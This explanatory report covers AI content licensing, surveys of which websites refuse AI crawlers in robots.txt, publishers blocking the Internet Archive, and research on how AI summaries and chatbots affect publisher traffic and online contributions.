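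Licensing deals are harder for open developers, which publish their models for anyone to use. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes how unclear copyright, complicated licences and differences between countries make it risky for them to share training data. A licence from a newspaper would rarely let them pass the articles on, so outsiders couldn't check or rebuild the model. Per-use fees don't suit them either, because they can't track what a model does on other people's computers.

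Rules could lower the barrier without making content free. Peukert wants a statutory licence open to every qualified developer, with larger companies paying more of the total. García's version would apply only to exclusive deals. A publisher could sell exclusively for, say, six months, after which any developer could buy access at an official rate. That rate would deliberately be set slightly below the price in a well-functioning market. Publishers could avoid it by not signing exclusive deals.

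Neither proposal solves the problem of dealing with so many owners. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that licensing works only for large, concentrated rights holders. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that when negotiation is impossible at the scale of the internet, judging uses afterwards, as fair use does, can leave society better off than either full copyright or none. A court can weigh the harm to a particular publisher against the value of its text for training, which a blanket rule can't do. But a developer has to build its model before it learns whether it should have paid, and a small developer is less able to survive a wrong guess.

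## Surveys of the sites that close to AI crawlers

Peyronnet's model predicts that the best sites will shut out AI crawlers first. Robots.txt files are public, so researchers can check which sites have tried to block AI crawlers. Reliable news sites refuse the crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, but it is harder to tell whether quality is the reason.

### How researchers count refusals

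Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, surveyed the million most visited sites in Google Chrome's usage data. In September 2025 they requested every site's robots.txt file, and 55.6% had one. For earlier years they used Common Crawl, which stores dated copies of robots.txt files along with web pages. Its releases since 2023 contain valid files for about 409,000 of the sites on average.

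The researchers then use software to determine which rule applies to each crawler and whether that rule blocks it from the whole site. Finally, they match the sites to other lists, such as ratings of news outlets, and compare the groups.

Small choices in the counting change the result. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, count a site as closed if it fully refuses at least one of 63 AI crawlers, and they leave out sites without a robots.txt file. By that count, 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites are closed. But a site without a file has refused nobody. If every working site counts, the shares fall to:

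1,908 ÷ 3,299 ≈ 58% of reputable sites and 45 ÷ 672 ≈ 7% of misinformation sites.

The gap survives here, but such choices make it risky to compare percentages from different surveys.

### What the files leave out

The files don't show whether crawlers obeyed them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found the declared crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl generally obeyed the files. Other operators are less careful to obey them. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how a local newsroom in California had to find another way to block the bots.

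Robots.txt surveys also miss sites that block crawlers by technical means. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting each site's home page under a neutral name and again under the name of an AI crawler. 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked requests under the name ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, an older name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

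Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, and the large gap in those files shrinks or disappears when researchers look at what servers do. Of the 56 misinformation sites whose servers turned away both names, only one also refused both in its robots.txt file, compared with 230 of 486 reputable sites. An owner who had decided to refuse Anthropic would probably have added the rule to robots.txt too, so many of these blocks may come from a hosting or security company's default settings.

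Sites can also object to AI crawling in their terms of service. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains that supplied three widely used training datasets. According to Chowdhury, the audit found that terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one of the datasets, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that robots.txt files restricted only 5% of the text in C4.

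Private contracts can make sites look more open to AI crawlers than they are. The Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 while refusing others, because their owners had licensed content to OpenAI. A survey that checks only for GPTBot would count these newspapers as open, although they are open mainly to a company that pays for their content.

### Closures since 2023

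Before ChatGPT, hardly any site had rules about AI. Longpre and colleagues found that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in the three datasets that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5%. For text from the most actively maintained domains, the share reached more than a quarter.

News sites closed to AI crawlers fastest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked the same reputable news sites through old copies in the Internet Archive. The share refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025.

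As growth slowed, the sites changed which crawlers they refused. The share refusing GPTBot was 53% in both May 2024 and May 2025, while the share refusing ClaudeBot rose from 7% to 42%. Sites that already refused OpenAI's crawler were adding its competitors' crawlers to their lists. OpenAI was also signing licences with publishers at the time, which may have helped keep GPTBot's figure flat.

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, find that about 75% of top news publishers blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023 onward, and that some of these publishers let the crawlers back in during 2024. Publishers that blocked crawlers may have lost visitors as a result.

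Sites across the web are much less likely to refuse AI crawlers than news sites are. In September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites fully refused GPTBot and 9.1% refused ClaudeBot. Some of those refusals have little to do with AI, since 4.0% of sites also refused Google's search crawler. Fewer sites refused the crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers. For example, 6.0% refused Perplexity's crawler.

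The newest survey, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), took a random sample of 600 business software and finance companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. It got usable results for 569 of the companies' sites on 7 October 2026. Only 18 refused an AI training crawler on any of six common pages, and three refused an AI search crawler. About 84 others named AI crawlers but did not refuse any for training. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they set their rules before collecting the data and published the results for each site.

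| Sites | Date | What counts as closed | Share closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 sites | September 2025 | Refuses GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top 100,000 sites | September 2025 | Refuses GPTBot | 13.4% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top million sites | September 2025 | Refuses GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | Refuses at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
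| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | Refuses at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Start-ups | October 2026 | Refuses at least one of seven AI training crawlers | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

### From blacklists to whitelists

Most sites that object to AI crawlers list the ones they refuse. These lists are hard to keep up to date. Known Agents, a company that sells tools for monitoring bots, tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers refuse only a fraction of them.

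Some publishers now refuse every bot that they haven't approved. Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes The Wall Street Journal, adopted this policy in May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The Journal's whitelist has more than 60 names, including search engines and three OpenAI bots. A Dow Jones executive said the change makes clear that everyone else "must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access."

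Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse bots by default. They include Reuters, The Register and several of News Corp's British and Australian papers. The magazine publisher People Inc. goes further and blocks unapproved bots on its servers. When it made this blocking the default, the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

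Whitelists are still rare, but they affect more than AI developers. Unlike a blacklist, a whitelist blocks unknown crawlers until the publisher approves them.

### Reliable sites and partisan sites

Both 2025 studies take their ratings of news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers grade outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched its ratings to the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets. OpenAI's GPTBot was unwelcome at:

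- 55.4% of outlets with high factual accuracy, 8.4% with mixed accuracy and 3.7% with low accuracy
- 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

The two studies had similar results, which suggests that the counting was accurate, but the ratings could still be wrong because any bias in the reviewers' judgments would affect both studies.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure that doesn't depend on reviewers. An earlier project had linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored each website by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it. Among about 15,000 scored sites, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones.

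By this measure, sites in the political centre still close more often, but the difference between left and right disappears. The claim that right-wing sites are especially open therefore depends on the reviewers' labels. The gap between centre and partisan sites is also recent. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan ones refused Common Crawl's crawler.

### What happens to open training text

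If moderate and reliable sites withdraw, partisan text should make up a larger share of what remains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this shift in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl that anyone can use to train a model. They compared its 2020 and 2025 releases by counting *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

The share from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. By the Twitter measure, the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, presumably as a share of text from sites with a score. Elsewhere, the paper compares the periods before and after 2023 and reports much larger rises of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. Both comparisons show a rise, but its size is uncertain.

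Left-wing and right-wing sites also use different words. In sentences about immigrants, "detention" was typical of left-wing sites and "illegal" of right-wing ones. A model trained on more text from both could learn both associations more strongly, but the researchers didn't train one.

They also don't claim that robots.txt caused the shift. Their comparison begins three years before OpenAI told sites how to refuse GPTBot, and paywalls, newspaper closures or changes in which pages Common Crawl collects could have contributed. Even in 2020, news from the most accurate outlets made up less than half a percent of the text, so developers who care about it have always had to seek it out. They can still give reliable sources more weight when choosing training data.

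FineWeb-Edu contains the text from FineWeb that a model classified as educational. More than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from domains that now refuse Common Crawl access to the same pages. However, the share of FineWeb that scores high enough to be included rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

By this score, other educational writing has so far made up for what the closed sites would have supplied. The score measures whether a text looks useful for teaching, not whether it is accurate, so a clear but wrong explanation could score well. It also covers only English.

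Old copies also remain available, because a site that closed to AI crawlers in 2024 didn't remove its 2019 pages from datasets that people had already downloaded. The closure may hardly matter for a subject like medieval history, but an open dataset can't include this year's news from a closed site.

### Does closure follow quality?

The news results fit Peyronnet's prediction that sites with the best alternatives leave first, but the education results fit it poorly. Only 9.0% of education sites in the top million refuse GPTBot, below the average for all sites. Universities publish plenty of good material, but they don't usually need each page to earn money. Only 4.0% of shopping sites, which want customers to find their products, refuse GPTBot. The start-ups in Mehri and colleagues' sample also want to be found, and they are even more open.

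A page's purpose therefore seems to predict whether it is closed to AI crawlers better than how good it is. This may still be consistent with the model, in which a site leaves because it can earn more elsewhere. But it is a mistake to read "quality" in the model as accuracy or usefulness and conclude that the open web is losing its best pages in general.

The top thousand sites also refuse GPTBot more than twice as often as the top million. Large sites are more likely to have lawyers, technical staff and licences to sell, and reputable news sites tend to be more popular than misinformation sites.

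Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked whether popularity could explain their result by comparing the popularity rankings of the closed sites in each group. The two groups looked alike among the 10,000 most popular sites but not below that, so the researchers conclude that popularity isn't the whole explanation. This is only a partial check, because it doesn't compare closure rates for equally popular reputable and misinformation sites. They also examined the 14 working misinformation sites in the top 10,000 by hand and found that four (29%) refused an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general but well below the rate for reputable news. A sample of 14 sites is weak evidence, but it suggests that popularity and type of site both matter.

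Shared ownership also complicates the count, because one newspaper chain can apply the same robots.txt rules to hundreds of titles, and a survey counts each as a separate refusal. In July 2024, 26 reputable news sites that had given PerplexityBot partial access blocked it completely, a month after reports that it ignored robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers follow the news about AI. That may be right, but the data would look the same if one company owned all 26 sites and made a single decision.

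Misinformation sites rarely refuse AI crawlers, and when they do, their reasons may be different. In most of the snapshots, they refused Huawei's PetalBot more often than any other AI crawler. Their owners may simply have wanted to reduce server load.

Software defaults are the least understood explanation for why sites refuse AI crawlers. Cloudflare can add its own section to a customer's robots.txt file, between recognisable markers. Mehri and colleagues found the markers in only one of 496 files, and none of the refusals came from such a section. Of the 18 sites that refused a training crawler, 15 named the crawler in the file, although the name could have come from a template.

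Cloudflare's managed section therefore explains none of the refusals in the start-ups' robots.txt files, though other templates may explain some. Cloudflare's defaults could still matter more elsewhere. The newest default, for new domains, took effect only three weeks before the survey and covers only pages with advertising, which few software companies have. It also blocks crawlers on the network, which doesn't show up in a survey of robots.txt files. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare sites of similar size, ownership and business model, and test how their servers respond to crawlers. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

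### Who else gets shut out

Text derived from Common Crawl's archive made up more than 80% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model. Publishers who want to keep their work out of AI models therefore have good reason to refuse its crawler, even though Common Crawl doesn't make a chatbot itself. By May 2025, 48% of reputable news sites refused it, up from 5% in September 2023.

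Large developers can work around this. OpenAI, for example, has its own crawler and a licence from News Corp. A university group or small company that trains an open model on FineWeb has neither, so a refusal aimed at the largest AI companies may harm their smallest competitors more. The political shift in open text would also affect these groups most, because they can't easily buy the missing journalism.

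As Chowdhury recounts, Longpre and colleagues warned that publishers reacting to commercial AI would also block archives and researchers. In a June 2026 article for Techdirt, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives examples of what is at risk. Researchers and journalists use crawlers to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and shoppers use them to compare prices.

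Small search engines face a similar problem with whitelists. The Atlantic admits only bots that belong to its licensing partners or send it significant traffic, and a new search engine can't send traffic to pages it isn't allowed to index. Access was unequal before AI, too. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe an early study of more than 7,500 sites in which the crawlers of popular search engines had better access than others. None of the recent surveys measures how many small search engines the new rules exclude.

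Surveys of robots.txt depend on open archives too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti relied on Common Crawl for historical data, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues relied on the Internet Archive. If sites block these archives completely, researchers will find it harder to learn when and how sites closed to AI crawlers.

### Newspapers and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and lets anyone read them through its Wayback Machine. In January 2026, the trade publication Nieman Lab found that 241 news sites in a database of 1,167 refused at least one bot associated with the Archive. By May the total was 382, including 342 local sites, according to Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*.

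The increase is probably smaller than those totals suggest, because the May count covered more bot names and more sites. It also included refusals of a bot that the Archive says it doesn't use, which reflect the publisher's wishes but don't block any crawling. As with the AI surveys, a few owners account for much of the total. About 80% of the sites in the January count belonged to USA Today Co., and by May five of the seven largest US local news publishers had sites on the list.

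Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Internet Archive to get articles they can't take from the newspapers directly. A New York Times spokesperson, quoted in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, objected that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content". The Guardian was most worried about the Archive's API, which would let an AI company collect articles in bulk. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn of The Guardian calling the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well organised. Reddit had already barred the Wayback Machine in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

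No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, but publishers would find such copying hard to detect because the requests would go to the Archive's servers. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls the fears understandable but unfounded. He says the Archive limits the rate of requests, filters them and watches for scraping, though he accepts that its defences could improve.

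The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* repeats a comment by the computer scientist Michael Nelson, who describes Common Crawl and the Internet Archive as "good guys" whose collections "the bad guys" use. Blocking only the AI companies leaves a gap if they can get the same articles from an archive. But a publisher could ask the Archive to restrict bulk downloads and still let it keep a copy, which would deal with most of the risk and harm the public much less than blocking the Archive.

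### What a reader or historian loses

An independent archive lets readers check whether a newspaper has changed a story. If a paper quietly removes a false accusation from an article, its own website shows only the new version, but the Wayback Machine may have a dated copy of the old one. Publishers can keep their own archives, but readers then have to trust the publisher about what it originally printed.

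Archives also preserve the work of newspapers that no longer exist. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, told fellow journalists in a petition that he relies on archived articles from papers that have closed. A local report may be the only detailed account of a council vote or a small-town trial. Most of the sites that now refuse the Archive's bots are local, so the gaps in its collection will tend to appear where historians have the fewest other sources.

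The record could also become less reliable as a whole. Graham's Techdirt article cites the technology writer Mike Masnick's warning that if trusted publications are missing from archives, the surviving record will be biased against good journalism. This is plausible because reputable sites were the most likely to refuse AI crawlers in the surveys, but nobody has measured the bias in the Internet Archive's own collection.

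A publisher can reverse most of its decisions about crawlers. If it signs a deal with an AI company next year, it can supply its back articles then. But blocking an archive's crawler can cause a permanent loss, because the archive can't go back and save a page as it looked on the day of an election. If the publisher edits the page, deletes it or goes out of business without keeping a copy, lifting the block won't recover the earlier version.

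## Traffic and publishing data: what happens to sites that block, sign or stay open

Business Insider got 55% fewer visits from search engines in April 2025 than in April 2022, and it cut 21% of its staff. UCLA Anderson Review presents this as one effect of searches that end without a click. But Google didn't give AI summaries to all its US users until May 2024, two years into that period, and its ranking rules and readers' interest in news may have changed too. To work out how much of a loss like this was caused by AI, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

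### Comparing one change with another

The usual method is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers compare how much sites affected by an event changed with how much similar, unaffected sites changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encyclopaedia's English edition gets 1,000 visits a day before Google launches AI summaries in English and 900 afterwards. The German edition, which the launch didn't affect, goes from 200 to 190. English fell by 10% and German by 5%. If English would also have fallen by 5% without the summaries, it would now have 950 visits, so the estimated effect is:

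900 ÷ 950 − 1 ≈ −5%.

The method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a summer when people read less. It assumes that both groups would have kept changing at the same rate without the event. Researchers can check whether they did so before the event, but cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

### Google's summaries and Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) applies the method to Wikipedia, which publishes traffic figures for every article. The first version, from February 2026, compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Google had launched AI Overviews in the US months before launching them in the countries where most readers of those editions live. The English articles lost about 15% of their daily views relative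 to the others.

Other researchers, including Peyronnet, have repeated that figure, but it is out of date. In an October 2026 revision, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compare about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, counting only visits directly from search engines. They find that English articles lost 5.45% of their monthly search visits relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. That is about 100 million visits a month.

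The choice of comparison language seems to explain most of the difference between the two versions. Using the new method with Japanese as the comparison, the researchers estimated a loss of 16.5%. They treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. German and French are probably better comparisons, but the estimate is imprecise, since it triples when the comparison language changes.

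The revised result passes a basic check, in which the researchers pretended the launch had happened two months early and found no effect. But the result has a fairly small margin for error. If the English and German trends drifted apart after the launch by more than 40% of their largest drift before it, the estimate would no longer be clearly different from zero. For French, the limit is 35%.

The 5% is also an average that includes many readers who never saw a summary. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so the loss per summary must be larger. The estimate also leaves out the other articles that lost visitors would have opened through links within Wikipedia.

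### A randomised test of AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured what happens when Google shows an AI summary. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

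Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside sites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summaries were hidden. The summaries cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. In searches that produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension only hid summaries.

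These figures also give a rough estimate for all Google searches. Without summaries, people would have made about 0.62 outside clicks per search. The summaries removed 0.24 clicks each from 42% of searches, or 0.10 per search overall, a loss of about 16%. This is compatible with the much smaller effect on Wikipedia, since the experiment took place almost two years after the launch and included only US users.

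*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing records in which people clicked a result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. This older evidence couldn't establish a cause, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment indicates that the summaries probably caused most of the gap. When the summaries were hidden, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on the rest (0.66), so little of the gap is likely to come from Google showing summaries for questions that rarely lead to a click.

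Google says the visits it still sends are higher quality. But in a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that people who saw summaries spent no longer on the sites they clicked through to and were no less likely to leave immediately. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 8% of clicks. People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches as people who saw them, and hiding the summaries didn't measurably change clicks on ads.

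Almost the whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Summaries further down made no difference to clicks. Google might therefore return many visits to publishers by moving summaries down the page. However, the experiment didn't randomize their position, so the questions that get a lower summary may differ from those that get one at the top.

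A third group of 295 people had all their searches sent to Google's AI Mode. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary search, but they may have been the people least interested in clicking through.

More than half of the searches that would have produced an AI Overview ended without a click to an outside site even when no Overview was shown. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure does not measure the share of visits publishers have lost to AI, because many of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

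### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots send fewer visitors to websites than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records of US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site from 5.4% of their ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of their Google searches. For almost three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT, the records show no clicks on its links.

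The comparison shows how many visits sites can expect as people move from one product to the other. That matters more now than in 2025, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google. The comparison doesn't show how often people click after ChatGPT searches the web, because a session may not involve a search, as when someone asks it to rewrite an email.

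ChatGPT also sends a larger share of its referrals than Google does to reference works, software tools, academic sites and sites for programmers, and a smaller share to sites funded by advertising. A newspaper that relies on advertising therefore gets few visitors from ChatGPT, both because it sends out few visitors overall and because a smaller share of them go to such sites.

ChatGPT's effect on ordinary searching is less clear. Shi and colleagues compared households that had started using it with households that started later. Five to seven months after starting, the first group's use of Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of its earlier average. But households choose when to start, and early users may have been changing their habits anyway.

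The researchers therefore also used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when ChatGPT's web search became available to people without an account. Households already using ChatGPT without an account didn't measurably reduce their ordinary searching overall, compared with households that had used Google's Gemini. Those that had searched little before reduced it by about 36%. This comparison measures something slightly different from the earlier one, but it is a reason not to treat 39% as the effect of AI search.

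### Pages crawled per visitor

Cloudflare's figures for pages crawled per visitor have changed enormously since mid-2025:

| Company | July 2025 | January 2026 | Mid-2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38,000 | 47,778 | Just under 2,000 | 484 |
| OpenAI | About 1,100 | Less than half the October figure | High hundreds | 782 |
| Perplexity | 194 | 111 | About 190 | 4,049 |

The figures for July 2025 and mid-2026 come from Chowdhury. The others come from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) by SEOmator, which sells tools for search visibility. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Anthropic's ratio was even higher in January 2025, at 286,000.

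Such large changes can have little to do with how many readers a company sends to websites. SEOmator attributes most of OpenAI's increase in 2026 to ChatGPT links that stopped passing on data about where a visitor had come from. The visitors may still have arrived, but Cloudflare could no longer count them. Anthropic's ratio fell sharply in the summer of 2026 as the company divided its crawling among several robots. A ratio also falls when a company crawls less, even if it sends no more visitors.

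Mistral sent sites ten visitors for every page it crawled in June 2025, a ratio of 0.1, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*. By October 2026, Cloudflare had counted no visitors from Mistral for three months running, so the ratio could no longer be calculated. PPC Land warns against comparing ratios from different publishers, because they count different things.

Even an accurate ratio can't show how many visitors a site has lost, because a developer may often crawl a page that appears in few answers.

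### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

A site that objects to this exchange can block the crawlers, as most large news sites have done. Zhao and Berman have the best evidence on what happened to those sites' traffic. Their main sample is 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and the Daily Mail. They also study a wider panel of the 500 most visited news sites, though the first 30 account for 70% of its traffic.

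Of the 30 sites, 24 blocked AI crawlers at some point, starting in mid-2023. Because the sites started blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each site that had just blocked with sites that hadn't yet or never did. The researchers dropped a site from the data if it later let the crawlers back in.

The traffic data come from three sources. Two are commercial estimates of total visits. The third, Comscore, records the browsing of a panel of US households, so it counts only human visits.

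| Traffic data | Change in weekly visits within six weeks of blocking | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (people only) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The agreement between the three sources is reassuring, because a fall in total visits could partly reflect the absence of blocked bots. But the estimate for human visits is imprecise, with a range that runs from a loss of a seventh of all readers to a small gain. A second statistical method puts the loss of human visits at about 2%, also with wide uncertainty, while a third puts it at roughly 6%, with a range that excludes zero.

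Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations. Sites that blocked had followed the same trend as the others beforehand, and a recent fall in traffic didn't make a site more likely to block. When the researchers assigned blocking dates at random, they found no similar decline. Of the 24 sites, 19 made no other change to their robots.txt files in the same period, and the other five made only minor ones.

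The sample is small. By the end, only six sites that had never blocked remained for comparison, so one big story that drew readers to them could noticeably affect the result. Four of the 30 sites belong to News Corp, so the sites didn't all make independent decisions.

The effect also seems to vary with site size and over time. In the wider panel, the 50 largest sites lost about 7%, the next 50 lost about 3%, and the remaining 400 had no measurable loss. Traffic estimates for small sites are less accurate, so this doesn't prove that they can block without losing readers. After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically different from zero, even for the largest sites.

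### Why would blocking cost readers?

Zhao and Berman suggest two explanations. Chatbots may mention a newspaper less often if it blocks their crawlers, so fewer people think to visit its site. The newspaper may also lose visits from links in chatbots' answers. They favour the first explanation because chatbots sent few visitors before May 2024 and the earlier decline in news traffic was mainly in direct visits, where readers type the address or use a bookmark.

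The timing makes that explanation hard to accept. Blocking a training crawler doesn't remove anything from a model that has already been trained, and OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Search until October 2024. Most answers in 2023 would have mentioned a newspaper about as often six weeks after it blocked as before. Even if chatbots had stopped mentioning it at once, it would be surprising for a famous newspaper to lose 7% of its visits so quickly as a result. The statistical result may be right, but neither explanation accounts for it well.

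A randomised test would help show the effect of blocking AI crawlers. A publisher can't block a crawler for only half its readers, but it could block it from a random half of its articles. The Washington Post has already run a randomised test on its own readers. In late 2024 it randomly assigned 37,561 people who searched its site to see either ordinary results or the same results with an added AI answer, according to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026).

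The main analysis stops in May 2024 to exclude the effect of AI Overviews. Blocking could reduce a site's traffic more in 2026, because chatbots now search the web for many more people and a site that refuses their search crawlers gives up those visits. The loss could also be smaller, because a site can now refuse OpenAI's training crawler and still admit its search crawler. Refusing OpenAI's crawlers does not affect Google's summaries. Direct visits and search visits to the 30 sites fell after May 2024, whichever crawlers they refused.

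### Is a 7% loss a high price?

Some publishers may accept fewer visitors now to get a better licence later, as Zhao and Berman point out. A rough calculation suggests that this could be sensible for a large one. The New York Times had 6.73 billion visits in 2023. If blocking cost it 7% of them for a whole year, it would lose about 471 million. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns $8.99 to $30.81 in advertising per 1,000 page views. At one page per visit, the loss would be:

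471 million ÷ 1,000 × $8.99 to $30.81 ≈ $4 million to $15 million a year.

Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The true cost of blocking would be higher if the lost visitors would have read several pages or subscribed, and lower if the effect fades after 20 weeks. Comparing the licence fee with this cost also assumes that blocking helps to win the licence, which nobody has shown. A local newspaper that no developer wants to pay would lose visitors and receive no fee.

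### Publishers that signed deals

Publishers with AI licensing deals at first had a much higher *click-through* rate than others, meaning that people who saw their links in AI products were more likely to follow them, according to Center for Journalism and Liberty findings reported in Brookings' commentary. This advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, during what the commentary calls a six-fold collapse in click-through from AI systems.

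The commentary doesn't name the source of these data or give the rates, so their reliability is hard to judge. Publishers with deals are also mostly famous, and people may have been more willing to click on a name they knew, so the early advantage doesn't show that deals brought readers.

At the end of 2025, publishers with deals still had higher click-through rates than publishers without them, but their rates had fallen by a larger proportion. This is probably because they started from higher rates, though a simple difference-in-differences comparison would wrongly suggest that signing a deal drives readers away. The fall does not show that the deals failed, since changes in chatbot design could reduce clicks for all publishers. A publisher can also gain visitors while its click-through rate falls, if its links appear often enough.

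The finding suggests that publishers can't count on a deal to protect their traffic. That fits the contracts, which commonly promise links but don't guarantee visits. Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees may replace lost advertising income but don't give a publisher the subscribers or the knowledge of its audience that visits bring. They add that a publisher that relied on Google's fees would depend on Google even more than one that relied on visitors from Google.

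### Do people still contribute?

Volunteers write much of what AI systems use, and they have less reason to do so if nobody visits their sites. Stack Overflow has the clearest decline. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that found a 25% drop in questions there within six months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study by Burtch, Lee and Chen that found a fall in activity on Stack Overflow but no comparable decline on Reddit. Burtch and colleagues thought this was because Reddit's users have stronger social ties.

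The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared the number of editors before and after ChatGPT's release and found no significant change in most languages. ChatGPT wasn't available in three of the five languages where the number did change. But the total for a language could stay steady even if fewer people edited the articles that ChatGPT replaces best.

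*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, looks for that kind of fall. It groups popular English articles by how closely ChatGPT's answers match them and compares how views and edits changed for each group in the year after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and Berman list it among the studies that found a decline in contributions. This design is better at detecting substitution, but it covers only articles that were among the 1,000 most viewed in some month.

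Zhang and colleagues found that AI search increased activity on Reddit. Google's AI Overviews can cite ordinary Reddit communities but not those marked as unsuitable for work, which still appear in ordinary search results. The researchers compared 105,012 communities of both kinds from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the others, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. There was no clear effect on new posts.

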